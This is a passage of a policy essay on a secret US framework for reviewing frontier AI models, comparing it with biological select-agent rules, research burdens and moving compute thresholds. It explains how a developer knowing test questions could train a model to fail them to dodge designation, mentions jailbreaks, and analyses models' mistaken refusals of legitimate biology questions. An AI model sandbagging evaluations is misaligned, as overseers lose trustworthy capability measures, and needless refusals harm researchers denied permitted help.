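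The classified benchmark was not due until August, so this was not a designation under the order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the decision, and officials relied on no formal test or agreed threshold.

The export rules include a list that assigns products to numbered control categories. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden administration rule would have added a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That left the department with a theory about what counts as an export that the essay considers strained. The department lifted the controls on 1 July, after a shutdown that lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count.

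On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would start with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement and reports that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The article argues that OpenAI responded to the request with Anthropic's experience in mind. The timing makes this plausible, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate.

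The left-leaning Center for American Progress and critics on the right called the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". That fairly describes the effect, since OpenAI waited for approval before launching. But a normal licensing system has written criteria and a deadline, and nobody had published either.

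Officials finished the framework at the end of July. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the staff did not intend to publish it or share the details with companies outside the process. However, people at the meeting told Semafor that the staff said they planned a public event to promote it.

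Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It reportedly defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so even a company that attended could not be sure whether its next model would qualify. Developers should submit models nearly ready for release. During the review, they must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

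The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This spares their developers a review, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. Excluding open-weight models is also an odd choice on security grounds, because a review before release is more useful when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Chinese developers, whose open-weight models worry US officials most, would probably not have joined a voluntary American framework, but it could have covered American developers.

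*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, but it had to supply an index of them, which *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes. The index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

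The earliest of those 28 records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving users of at least one model they call "covered" before they had finished writing down the process. The index does not name the model. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have approved access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding" and posted the text online, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent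 external auditor, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a first committee meeting on compliance. The White House gave no date for the auditors' findings.

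These duties apply to the company whether or not the NSA considers a particular model dangerous. In that respect the accord, though voluntary, resembles the law Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for regulating developers. The accord does not help anyone predict which models the government will want to review.

### The case for secrecy

A published test is easier to cheat. Leaked questions usually inflate a model's score, but a developer that wants to avoid designation wants a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to fail them, and if it also knew the cut-off, it could stop that training once the score fell just below the cut-off.

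Publishing the tests could help attackers as well. A detailed set of tasks would show them which uses of a model the NSA takes most seriously, and might reveal what the agency knows about flaws in particular software. A list of trusted partners would reveal which organisations have access to a powerful model before anyone else. The government, however, says it is withholding the partners' names because it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists.

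In its October refusal, the Office of the National Cyber Director went further and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for test questions, but less plausible for all seven pages of a framework that officials had already gone through with several companies, especially if much of it covers confidentiality, deadlines and staff access, as the reports suggest. Parts of it may be sensitive, but the government maintains that it cannot usefully separate those from the rest.

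### The case against it

Developers need to know the criteria in order to plan. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. By the end of the run, the developer may already be promising customers a launch date. A bank or hospital that builds its systems on a model also needs some idea of whether the government might take it away, and Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June.

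Secrecy is harder on small companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. Three of them commented on the draft, while smaller firms still do not know what it contains. Industry sources warned Semafor that some smaller firms may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The framework relies on developers coming forward, so officials could miss models they would have wanted to see.

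Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model and denies it to the other, or that delays a model because the president's family has invested in a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility had motivated the shutdown.

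In the two June cases, Anthropic lost both its models for 19 days, while OpenAI could still serve a small group of partners during a delay of about two weeks. The government may have had good reasons for the difference. Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, and Fable 5 may also have been more dangerous or easier to jailbreak. But without the criteria or the test results, nobody outside the government can check whether the decisions were fair, and even if they were, officials cannot prove it.

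Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The botulinum objectors could warn HHS about a practical problem because the department had published its proposal. If the classified benchmark has a flaw, such as a label in the software that gives away an answer, only people who have seen the benchmark can report it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which might help, but the officials choose who sees them.

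More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to Semafor. They could make that case without showing that every test question should be public.

### What officials could publish

Other controls already combine public rules with secret methods. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades set numerical limits for encryption and computer hardware, so a company could look up whether its product was covered while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

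HHS did something similar with conotoxins, publishing the new limit but not the attack scenarios behind it. Publishing the select agent list reveals which microbes the government fears most, but officials accept this because laboratories cannot obey a list they haven't seen. The law does exempt from public-records requests any registration documents that would reveal which laboratory holds which agent.

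A covered frontier model designation could follow the same pattern:

| Element | Could officials publish it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of ability that count | Yes | OpenAI already publishes a detailed description of its Critical threshold for hacking |
| Test questions and methods | No | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them |
| Cut-off score | Probably not | A developer could aim just below it |
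| Time limits and possible outcomes | Yes | They are of no use to an attacker |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Yes | Applicants need them, and outsiders could check for favouritism |
| Names of trusted partners | Some | A few may be attractive targets, but others announce their access themselves |
| Names of covered models | Yes, by the time of release | Customers need to know which restrictions apply |
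| Reasons for restricting a model | In summary | Officials can leave out the technical findings |

Developers could not predict every decision from a published description of the relevant abilities. De Mooy suggests adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, before the classified tests so that developers know when to expect a review. The screen would have the weaknesses of any such filter, but it would give most developers the early warning they now lack, without revealing what the NSA tests for.

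De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. If testing needed more than 30 days, reviewers would have to restrict the model on incomplete evidence or allow its release. The alternative is an open-ended review, which is close to a ban for a product that competitors may overtake within months.

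Publishing annual figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the result would be less contentious. Because there are only a handful of developers, outsiders might guess which company a figure referred to, but it would be hard to argue that the length of a review is a military secret. But days after the June order, according to De Mooy, the government reportedly told its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

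The test results would still be secret, so someone outside the reviewing agencies, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, would need clearance to see them. They could then compare the scores of different companies' models with the restrictions each model received, and find out whether officials had treated similar models alike, without making any test questions public.

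## What a designation costs research and access

Much of the burden of a designation falls on people who pose no threat. Laboratories pay for locks and background checks, scientists lose time to paperwork, and some decide to study something else. Officials need some idea of these burdens to judge whether a designation is worth making, but few researchers have tried to measure them. The most careful study covers research on anthrax and Ebola after the American laws of 2001 and 2002.

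### Papers per million dollars

In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared scientific papers on the two agents from before and after the laws. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the select agent list. They excluded papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and used two databases of federal grants to work out how many papers each million dollars had produced. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages, from which the cost of a paper follows:

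| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The cost of an anthrax paper rose more than fivefold, and that of an Ebola paper more than doubled. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also became about 50% more expensive. If a general rise of that size affected all three, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

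The rules may not explain all of that either. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money funded, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal experiments at high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse works for CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has a stake in the answer, but the objections are fair. Funding also grew quickly after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably went to projects that produce few papers.

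Dias and colleagues found that the total number of papers, authors and institutions in the field rose after 2002. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) lists several predicted harms that did not appear: American scientists did not leave en masse, no "gatekeeper" institutions came to dominate, and the Army collaborated more than before. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They declined for the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, so controls on holding and shipping those bacteria can't fully explain the decline.

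The study did find faster turnover. Many of the new scientists who entered select agent research soon left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella* research. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

The scientists the team interviewed complained mostly about paperwork and delay. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that in 1998 she needed about a month to get clearance for a laboratory of the highest security level. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to enter even a laboratory one level below. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. The select agent programme caused only part of these delays, because the Army adds its own rules to the law and other countries had passed similar restrictions.

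### Research that stopped

Abandoned research leaves no papers to count, so it is harder to measure. Casadevall and Relman (2010) instead looked for a gap in the literature. The anthrax bacterium needs both its toxins and its capsule, a protective coat, to be fully virulent. Scientists could study the toxins in a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules, but every strain with a capsule was on the list. A database search returned 1,049 papers for the toxins and 171 for the capsule.

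Casadevall and Relman thought the rules were the most likely reason. But their totals combined papers published before and after the rules, and anthrax toxins also interest cancer researchers. Comparing the two periods would have been more convincing.

Some laboratories destroyed their microbes. KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011) describes a survey by Casadevall and Michael Imperiale that documented 13 cases. Imperiale said the survey could not show how common the practice was. Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist in Nebraska, destroyed her cultures of a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep because she could not get the money to comply. A government laboratory had duplicates of hers, but she knew of colleagues who had to destroy unique samples. The CDC replied that it helps scientists transfer collections and often pays for shipping. Casadevall answered that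 a hospital has only a few days to arrange a transfer after finding a select agent in a patient, and that destroying the sample is easier.

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of why people leave, based on interviews with researchers, safety staff, companies and public laboratories. Many scientists working on the SARS coronavirus closed their programmes when it was added to the list in 2012. One of them, who knew the rules from working with another select agent, left mainly to avoid the paperwork. Several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but kept hiring people to study tuberculosis, which also needs high containment. This suggests that the list itself was deterring the universities. The interviewees were too few to show how widespread any of this was.

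Berger and colleagues also found large costs that no regulation had explicitly imposed. A 2017 rule required laboratories to have validated methods for killing select agents, and to keep the data. Laboratories had to run new experiments to produce the data, although the rule did not order them. The work cost from about $100,000 for two less dangerous agents to several million dollars for a large programme, and the money came out of research budgets.

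A rule can drive researchers away even if it is cheap to follow. Most institutions spent little on the 2014 policy for dual-use research, apart from staff time. Yet at one university, 5 of the 10 investigators using tiny, otherwise exempt amounts of botulinum toxin stopped using it because of the dual-use policies, and at another, 9 of 10 did. Some researchers disliked having one more review, and others resented the suggestion that their work was dangerous.

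The programme has also shrunk. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) counted 388 registered entities and 13,609 approved people. By the end of 2024 there were 230 entities (41% fewer) and 8,902 people (35% fewer). The rules did not cause all of this decline, as the list also became shorter. Berger and colleagues note that 27 institutions withdrew in 2015 and 16 in 2016, some to reduce administrative work, but others because their research had changed or moved to another institution.

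The National Research Council wanted an independent, separately funded evaluation of the programme because "dueling anecdotes" were no basis for policy. Sixteen years later, Wells, Grisham and Parker wrote in *Trimming tiers* (2025) that there was still no mechanism for finding out whether the rules reduce risk.

### Dearer research, lost research and research abroad

Higher costs and lost research call for different responses. After 2002 anthrax research became less efficient but still grew, because the government spent much more on it. Extra funding can offset higher costs, and the National Research Council recommended a separate category of federal funding for security and compliance. Funding helps less once an experienced SARS researcher has moved to another virus, and it cannot replace a unique strain that someone has destroyed.

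There is little evidence on how much work has moved abroad. Berger and colleagues list such moves as a possible consequence, and participants in the workshop held by Gillum and colleagues feared that research would move to less regulated places, but neither group counted cases. Dias and colleagues measured joint authorship, which can change even if no laboratory moves.

Projects are easier to count when the government stops funding a whole category of research. The pause on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017 initially stopped 21 projects on influenza, SARS and MERS, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. In 2025 NIH paused 40 projects. The difference is weak evidence of how much science each pause prevented, because a project can be a small part of a grant or a laboratory's main work, and the staff of a paused project may find something else useful to do.

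So far, there are mostly predictions about the 2026 policy's effects. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the policy would leave the country less ready for outbreaks. One asked what gap in the existing safeguards another review board would fill. They spoke in August, before the policy's planned start in mid-November.

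### Weighing the harm to research

In the 2018 Farm Bill, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Agriculture to weigh harm to research before listing an agent. That harm counts against listing if it would "substantially outweigh the risk" of leaving the agent off the list.

This gives research limited protection. Only work on solutions to the disease itself counts, so a scientist who uses a toxin to study nerves gets no help from it. The word "substantially" also favours listing in close cases, and the Secretary only has to consider the harm, along with the other criteria. Still, the Department of Agriculture has to think about lost research, and it gave the burden on vaccine work as one reason for removing Brucella. It had already made a similar judgement about soybean rust, a crop disease. Casadevall and Relman say soybean rust came off the list partly because farmers urgently needed research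 on how to manage it.

An equivalent clause for AI might require officials to consider whether designating a model would substantially hinder work on defences against the harms they fear from it, and whether that loss would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the model undesignated. That work would include finding and repairing software flaws if the model has advanced hacking skills, or developing vaccines and treatments and detecting outbreaks if it could help make a biological weapon. The clause should also mention safety testing, because testers need access to a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it is.

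Officials should assess separately how each duty attached to a designation would affect research and access. Requiring a developer to guard its model's weights against theft has almost no effect on outside researchers, because the developer can still let thousands of people use the model over the internet. Cutting off public access, however, may hinder their research a great deal. Security and access are harder to separate for listed pathogens, since a laboratory has to hold an agent to work on it.

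The risk of leaving a model undesignated also depends on what else attackers can get. If they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, restricting the closed one gives little protection, and defenders who follow the rules lose the better tool. The release of such an open-weight model could make an assessment wrong within six months, so each assessment would need an expiry date.

### Who loses when a model is restricted

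Security defenders often need to ask a model for the same things attackers do. A defender may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model can't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers by the request alone. Developers have responded by giving selected defenders more access than the public. Anthropic, for instance, gave organisations in its Project Glasswing programme access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software.

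The results suggest that access is only part of the problem. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some repairs may be finished but not yet recorded, and others take time. But if maintainers are already far behind, admitting more organisations to search for flaws will mostly add to their backlog. The people who write the repairs, many of them volunteers on small open-source projects, may need access more than another large security team does.

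Biologists encounter restrictions mainly when a model refuses a request. OpenAI's two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, one counting refusals as correct and one not, give a rough idea of how often this happens. Judging by the differences, the model refused or held back on about 4% of questions about errors in published protocols, 7% of those on virology experiments, 15% of those on unpublished protocols and 27% of those on tacit laboratory knowledge. Working scientists ask questions like these, but OpenAI chose the tests for their relevance to weapons, so the rate for biology as a whole should be much lower.

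A low average rate of mistaken refusals can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 4 of every 1,000 requests, and 10 of every 1,000 come from biologists. If all the mistaken refusals are of biologists' requests, the model wrongly refuses 40% of what they ask and nothing that anyone else does. A developer that reports only the overall rate could honestly describe its filters as almost unnoticeable. Separate rates for microbiologists, security researchers and clinicians would be more useful.

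Outside safety testers have a related difficulty because they can't tell whether a public model that refuses a dangerous task could do it. Without a "helpful-only" version like the one OpenAI's staff tested, they may underestimate the model and have trouble checking whether the company's filters block more than they need to.

Foreign users can lose access because of their nationality, whatever they use the model for. The export controls of June 2026 were aimed at foreign users, though Americans lost access too. Select agent laboratories have a milder version of this problem. Background checks take longer for foreign scientists, and Berger and colleagues found that some laboratories had stopped hiring them because the laboratories could not afford to pay people still waiting for clearance.

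The American framework leaves out open-weight developers. If a future rule did cover them, approved-user schemes would help little, since a developer can't check who runs a file that anyone can download. The developer would have to either keep the weights to itself or remove the dangerous ability before release, which would take it away from legitimate users too.

### Tiers, exemptions and approved users

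The usual remedy is to put the heaviest duties on the most dangerous items. The National Research Council recommended this for pathogens in 2009, arguing that applying the same rules to more than 80 agents drew attention away from the worst ones. Tier 1, a category for the most dangerous agents, followed in 2012. But SARS research fell in the lower tier, and the registration, inspections and records required there were enough to deter the scientists who gave it up that year. A tiered system therefore saves people work only if the bottom tier has few requirements.

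A tiered system can also fail because of how a building is laid out. Berger and colleagues report that research laboratories rearranged their rooms so that fewer people needed Tier 1 clearance, which can cost more than $2,000 a person. Many public health and veterinary laboratories could not do this because they test for everything in shared rooms, so they would have had to enrol nearly all their staff. Several gave up their Tier 1 status or left the programme. A hospital or small company that uses one AI model for everything could have the same problem if everyone with an account had to follow the rules for its security team.

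Exemptions for diagnosis and defence can fail to protect that work if their conditions are too burdensome. The select agent rules exempt diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent while testing samples, but the laboratories have to report it within seven days. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents because they worried about the time reporting would take in an outbreak and about penalties for mistakes in the forms. An AI exemption for people who repair software could fail in the same way if a volunteer had to document every request and risked a fine for an error.

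In an approved-user scheme, a company or agency checks who someone is and what they do before letting them use a model with fewer refusals. American select agent laboratories have worked this way for two decades, and their experience suggests that approval should be portable. Most host institutions require visiting scientists to join the host's programme even if they already have approval at home. As a result, many laboratories cut back or ended their visitor programmes, and researchers lost training and collaborations. If each AI company ran its own checks, a security researcher who works with four companies' models would have to apply four times. A shared credential would avoid that, but a mistake in granting it would affect all four companies.

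A developer that hosts its own AI model can keep logs, limit what each user can do and withdraw access in seconds. It can therefore approve people on less evidence than a laboratory needs before handing over a vial, then monitor how they use the model. That should help small organisations without a compliance office. The roughly 100 organisations with approved access to covered models are a small share of the hospitals, utilities and software projects with systems to defend.

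No screening method finds every dangerous applicant. The National Research Council warned that the harder screeners try not to miss one, the more innocent people they turn away. Officials could at least track both kinds of failure by publishing how many people applied, how long they waited, how many were refused and how many later misused their access.

### Deterrence as a purpose

A defender of these rules can reply that they are partly meant to deter people from working with listed agents. Someone could steal, mishandle or misuse anthrax at any laboratory that holds it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at an Army laboratory, so even approved scientists at official institutions add some risk. If a rule leads people with only a casual interest to use something safer, it reduces that risk. Wells and colleagues, who want it to be easier to remove agents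 from the list, write that the government expects its rules to discourage some research and may want them to.

This is a good argument when the work has a safe substitute. Some of the botulinum researchers were using the toxin as a tool and could switch to another reagent, so society may have lost little. Scientists also mostly accept the need for rules. Sutton's *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (2009) reports that 93.4% of the investigators surveyed agreed that select agents should be regulated, although they were also very anxious about breaking a rule by accident.

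The argument is weaker when a listing discourages work that would have reduced the danger. Casadevall and Relman describe a circle in which an agent is more likely to be listed if it has no vaccine or treatment, and the listing then slows the research that could produce one. In the case of SARS, researchers left the field after 2012, and eight years later a closely related virus caused a pandemic. Nobody knows whether their work would have made a difference, but officials in 2012 could not have ruled it out.

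Regulators also have little control over whom a rule deters. The SARS researcher who understood the paperwork and left was the kind of experienced person the programme should keep. A determined attacker might not apply for permission at all, and can collect some select agents from soil or dead animals. With AI, an attacker can use an open-weight model or try to trick a closed one, while a hospital's security staff will probably follow the rules and wait for approval.

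The benefits of deterrence are as poorly measured as its costs. Morse reports that laboratories filed no reports of stolen agents between 2004 and 2010, and that investigators confirmed only one loss, during shipping, in a period with 3,412 transfers. The rules may have prevented thefts, or few people may have attempted any.

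## Reviewing the list and moving the threshold

A designation can go out of date even if the microbe or model stays the same. A new vaccine makes a microbe less useful as a weapon, and a cheaper training method lets a small company match last year's best models. Governments have tried to keep up with fixed review dates, emergency additions and thresholds that move by formula. Researchers have also suggested reviews triggered by important events.

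### Fixed dates

The U.S. Congress requires the Department of Agriculture to review and republish its select agent list every two years, and the Department of Health and Human Services has the same duty for human pathogens. Both departments published their latest revisions in December 2024, almost eight years after the previous ones in January 2017.

In its final rule, APHIS wrote that it had "initiated" the review within two years of completing the last one. On that reading, the law sets a deadline for starting a review but not for finishing it. If every review took five years and the next began two years later, the list would change once every seven years and the department could still say it had always complied. Outsiders can't easily check when a review started. The first public notice came in March 2020, more than three years after the 2017 rule, so if APHIS counts from that rule, it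 must be treating earlier internal work as the start of the review.

The pandemic, which began the same month as the notice, must have slowed the review. The departments also gave themselves a lot of other work. About a third of the headings in HHS's proposal concerned entries on the list, and the rest covered matters such as wastewater treatment, training and record-keeping. APHIS proposed a similar mixture. Commenters largely supported its changes to the list but objected to many of the others on legal and practical grounds, and APHIS issued a final rule that dealt only with the list. It could probably have finished sooner by separating the list changes from the others at the start.

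When two agencies are in charge, their lists can also become inconsistent. APHIS shares responsibility for Nipah virus but forgot to propose moving it into Tier 1 when HHS did, so it had to make the change in its final rule.

A late review is still better than none. No statute required a review of the 15 agents in the 2012 dual-use policy, and officials left the list unchanged for more than a decade, adding no coronavirus even during the Covid pandemic.

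### Emergency additions

The select agent laws also require the departments to revise their lists as necessary between reviews. In November 2021, HHS added chimeras to its list. These are viruses made in a laboratory by combining SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, with virulence factors from the original SARS virus. SARS killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it but spread much less easily than Covid. A chimera might have been as deadly as SARS and spread as easily as Covid.

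The original SARS virus had been on the list since 2012, but SARS-CoV-2 was not, and listing it would have put thousands of ordinary Covid laboratories under the select agent rules. HHS listed only hybrids of the two viruses. It also made creating such a hybrid a restricted experiment, which a laboratory may not start without approval.

HHS issued an interim final rule that took effect at once, and invited comments afterwards. It published the final rule, with its replies to the comments, in March 2023. Laboratories had to comply for 16 months before they learned whether their objections had made any difference. That delay is tolerable for a narrow category that few laboratories were likely to need, but the designation of an AI model could stop mattering in less time than that.

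The procedure would suit AI better if designations had a short expiry date. An agency could designate a model immediately, but the designation would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the agency had published its reasons. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was as fast as the chimera listing, but no rule required the department to explain it later.

Emergency powers are also much better suited to adding agents to a list than to removing them. HHS could in principle use the same procedure to remove an agent, but keeping a harmless agent on the list never creates an emergency.

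### Thresholds that move with the field

A regulator can avoid some of this work by tying the threshold to something that changes on its own, such as the power of the best open-weight model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It did not control open-weight models and, according to its introduction, would also exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

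The legal text is less direct. It exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than "the number needed to train" a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judging capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Officials would therefore have had to measure the best open-weight model's capability, work out how much compute was needed to match it, and compare that with the compute used to train the closed model, rather than compare the two models' scores.

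The conversion could have defeated the exemption's purpose. Suppose the best open-weight model performs as well as closed models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but better methods let its developer use only 5 × 10^25. If "needed" refers to the operations other developers used, closed models below 3 × 10^26 are exempt. If it refers to the fewest anyone has used, only closed models below 5 × 10^25 are exempt. The rule started at 10^26, so the exemption would then have no effect. Exporters could classify their own models using the bureau's guidance or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, so one of these bodies would have had to decide what "needed" meant.

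Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. According to GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked GAO to decide whether the press release was a rule. Formal repeal has been slow. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that the department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later.

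The "state-of-the-art" test in the White House framework of July 2026 also seems to be a relative threshold, though Tech Brew found its meaning "a little murky". The export rule at least specified the best open-weight model as its reference point and included a way to identify it.

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models small without anyone having to revise it. But a model's position in the field is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. If the best open-weight model could help someone make a weapon, a slightly weaker closed model would be exempt even if it could do so too. This exemption makes sense for export controls, but makes less sense for duties such as reporting serious incidents, which are useful whatever competitors have released. A developer could also exempt its older closed models by publishing the weights of a slightly better one.

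### Reviews set off by events

The workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues considered how often experts should update the models they use to estimate AI risk. Participants did not settle on a frequency, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update, and that a calendar alone was not enough. Their examples of such changes were:

- the release of a significantly more capable model
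- the documentation of a new kind of attack
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- the discovery that a core assumption no longer holds

If reviews only follow a fixed schedule, people can be left with an outdated risk model when the field is changing quickly, and can end up repeating work when little has changed.

The participants wanted whoever maintains a risk model to record each assumption behind it, the evidence for it and how confident they are. They were not discussing designation lists, but officials could usefully keep the same record for a list's threshold. The EU's figure of 10^25, for example, assumes that a developer needs roughly that much compute to match the most advanced models. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about a third of that amount, cast doubt on this in December 2024. An event-based rule could have required the Commission to review the figure then and say whether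 it still stood.

Someone has to notice the event, though, and officials can't see some of the best evidence, such as companies' records of how people use their models. The workshop's participants also worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation were too short of resources to keep up. An agency that reviewed its list after every major release might do little else. One that wanted to avoid a review could decide that the latest release was not "significantly" more capable. Adding a fixed annual review date would limit such avoidance, because the agency would have to review the list even if it had recognised no events.

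### What happened to the supercomputer limits

The United States has the longest experience with a numerical threshold for computing, through its export controls. From the early 1990s until 2006, the government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) for these controls. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. Two years later it sorted countries into four groups with different limits. Exporters to one group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones.

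After American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress passed a law in November 1997 that required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those 50 or so countries. The president could raise the threshold, but only after giving Congress 180 days' notice.

| Notification limit (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Approximate delay |
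|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | November 1997 | February 1998 | 3 months |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 | 7 months |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 6 months |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 | 6 months |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 | 2 months |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | 2 months |

The last two changes were quicker because Congress had cut the notice period to 60 days. Even so, the limits could hardly keep up with faster computers. The administration announced the 12,500 limit within days of the 6,500 one taking effect, and the 85,000 limit before the 28,000 one had taken effect. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the government restricted.

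Faster computers explain only part of the increase. The limit rose 95-fold between 1996, when the government first used 2,000 MTOPS for this group, and 2002. Computers doubling in speed every 18 months would have become about 17 times faster in that time. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, which accounts for some of the difference, but policy became looser too. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits throughout. In 2002, Congress's auditors concluded that the administration had not fully justified the last increase.

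The auditors had already found a worse problem in 2000. A country could buy many computers below the limit and link them to do the work of a larger one. A limit on single machines could have prevented this only if it was low enough to cover ordinary office computers. Developers can get round a limit on training compute in a similar way, by distilling a large model into a smaller one or letting a small model run for longer.

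In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights vector processors, which were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, three times as heavily as ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). The new measure distinguished specialised machines from racks of commercial chips better than MTOPS had. Officials had spent more than a decade revising the MTOPS limit before they changed the measure, and they have since had to raise the new limit too.

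### Up or down

The supercomputer limits followed what officials could still control, so they only ever went up. A computer fast enough to help design a nuclear weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002, but by then such computers were so common that controlling them was impractical.

An AI threshold could reasonably move up or down, depending on its purpose. To cover the most advanced models, it has to rise as developers use more compute. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the largest training runs double in size every 5.2 months and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years a threshold of 10^25 should have risen to about 2.5 × 10^26 for the first purpose, or fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24 for the second. These figures differ by a factor of about 220, so an instruction to "keep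 the threshold up to date" gives very little guidance until someone chooses the purpose.

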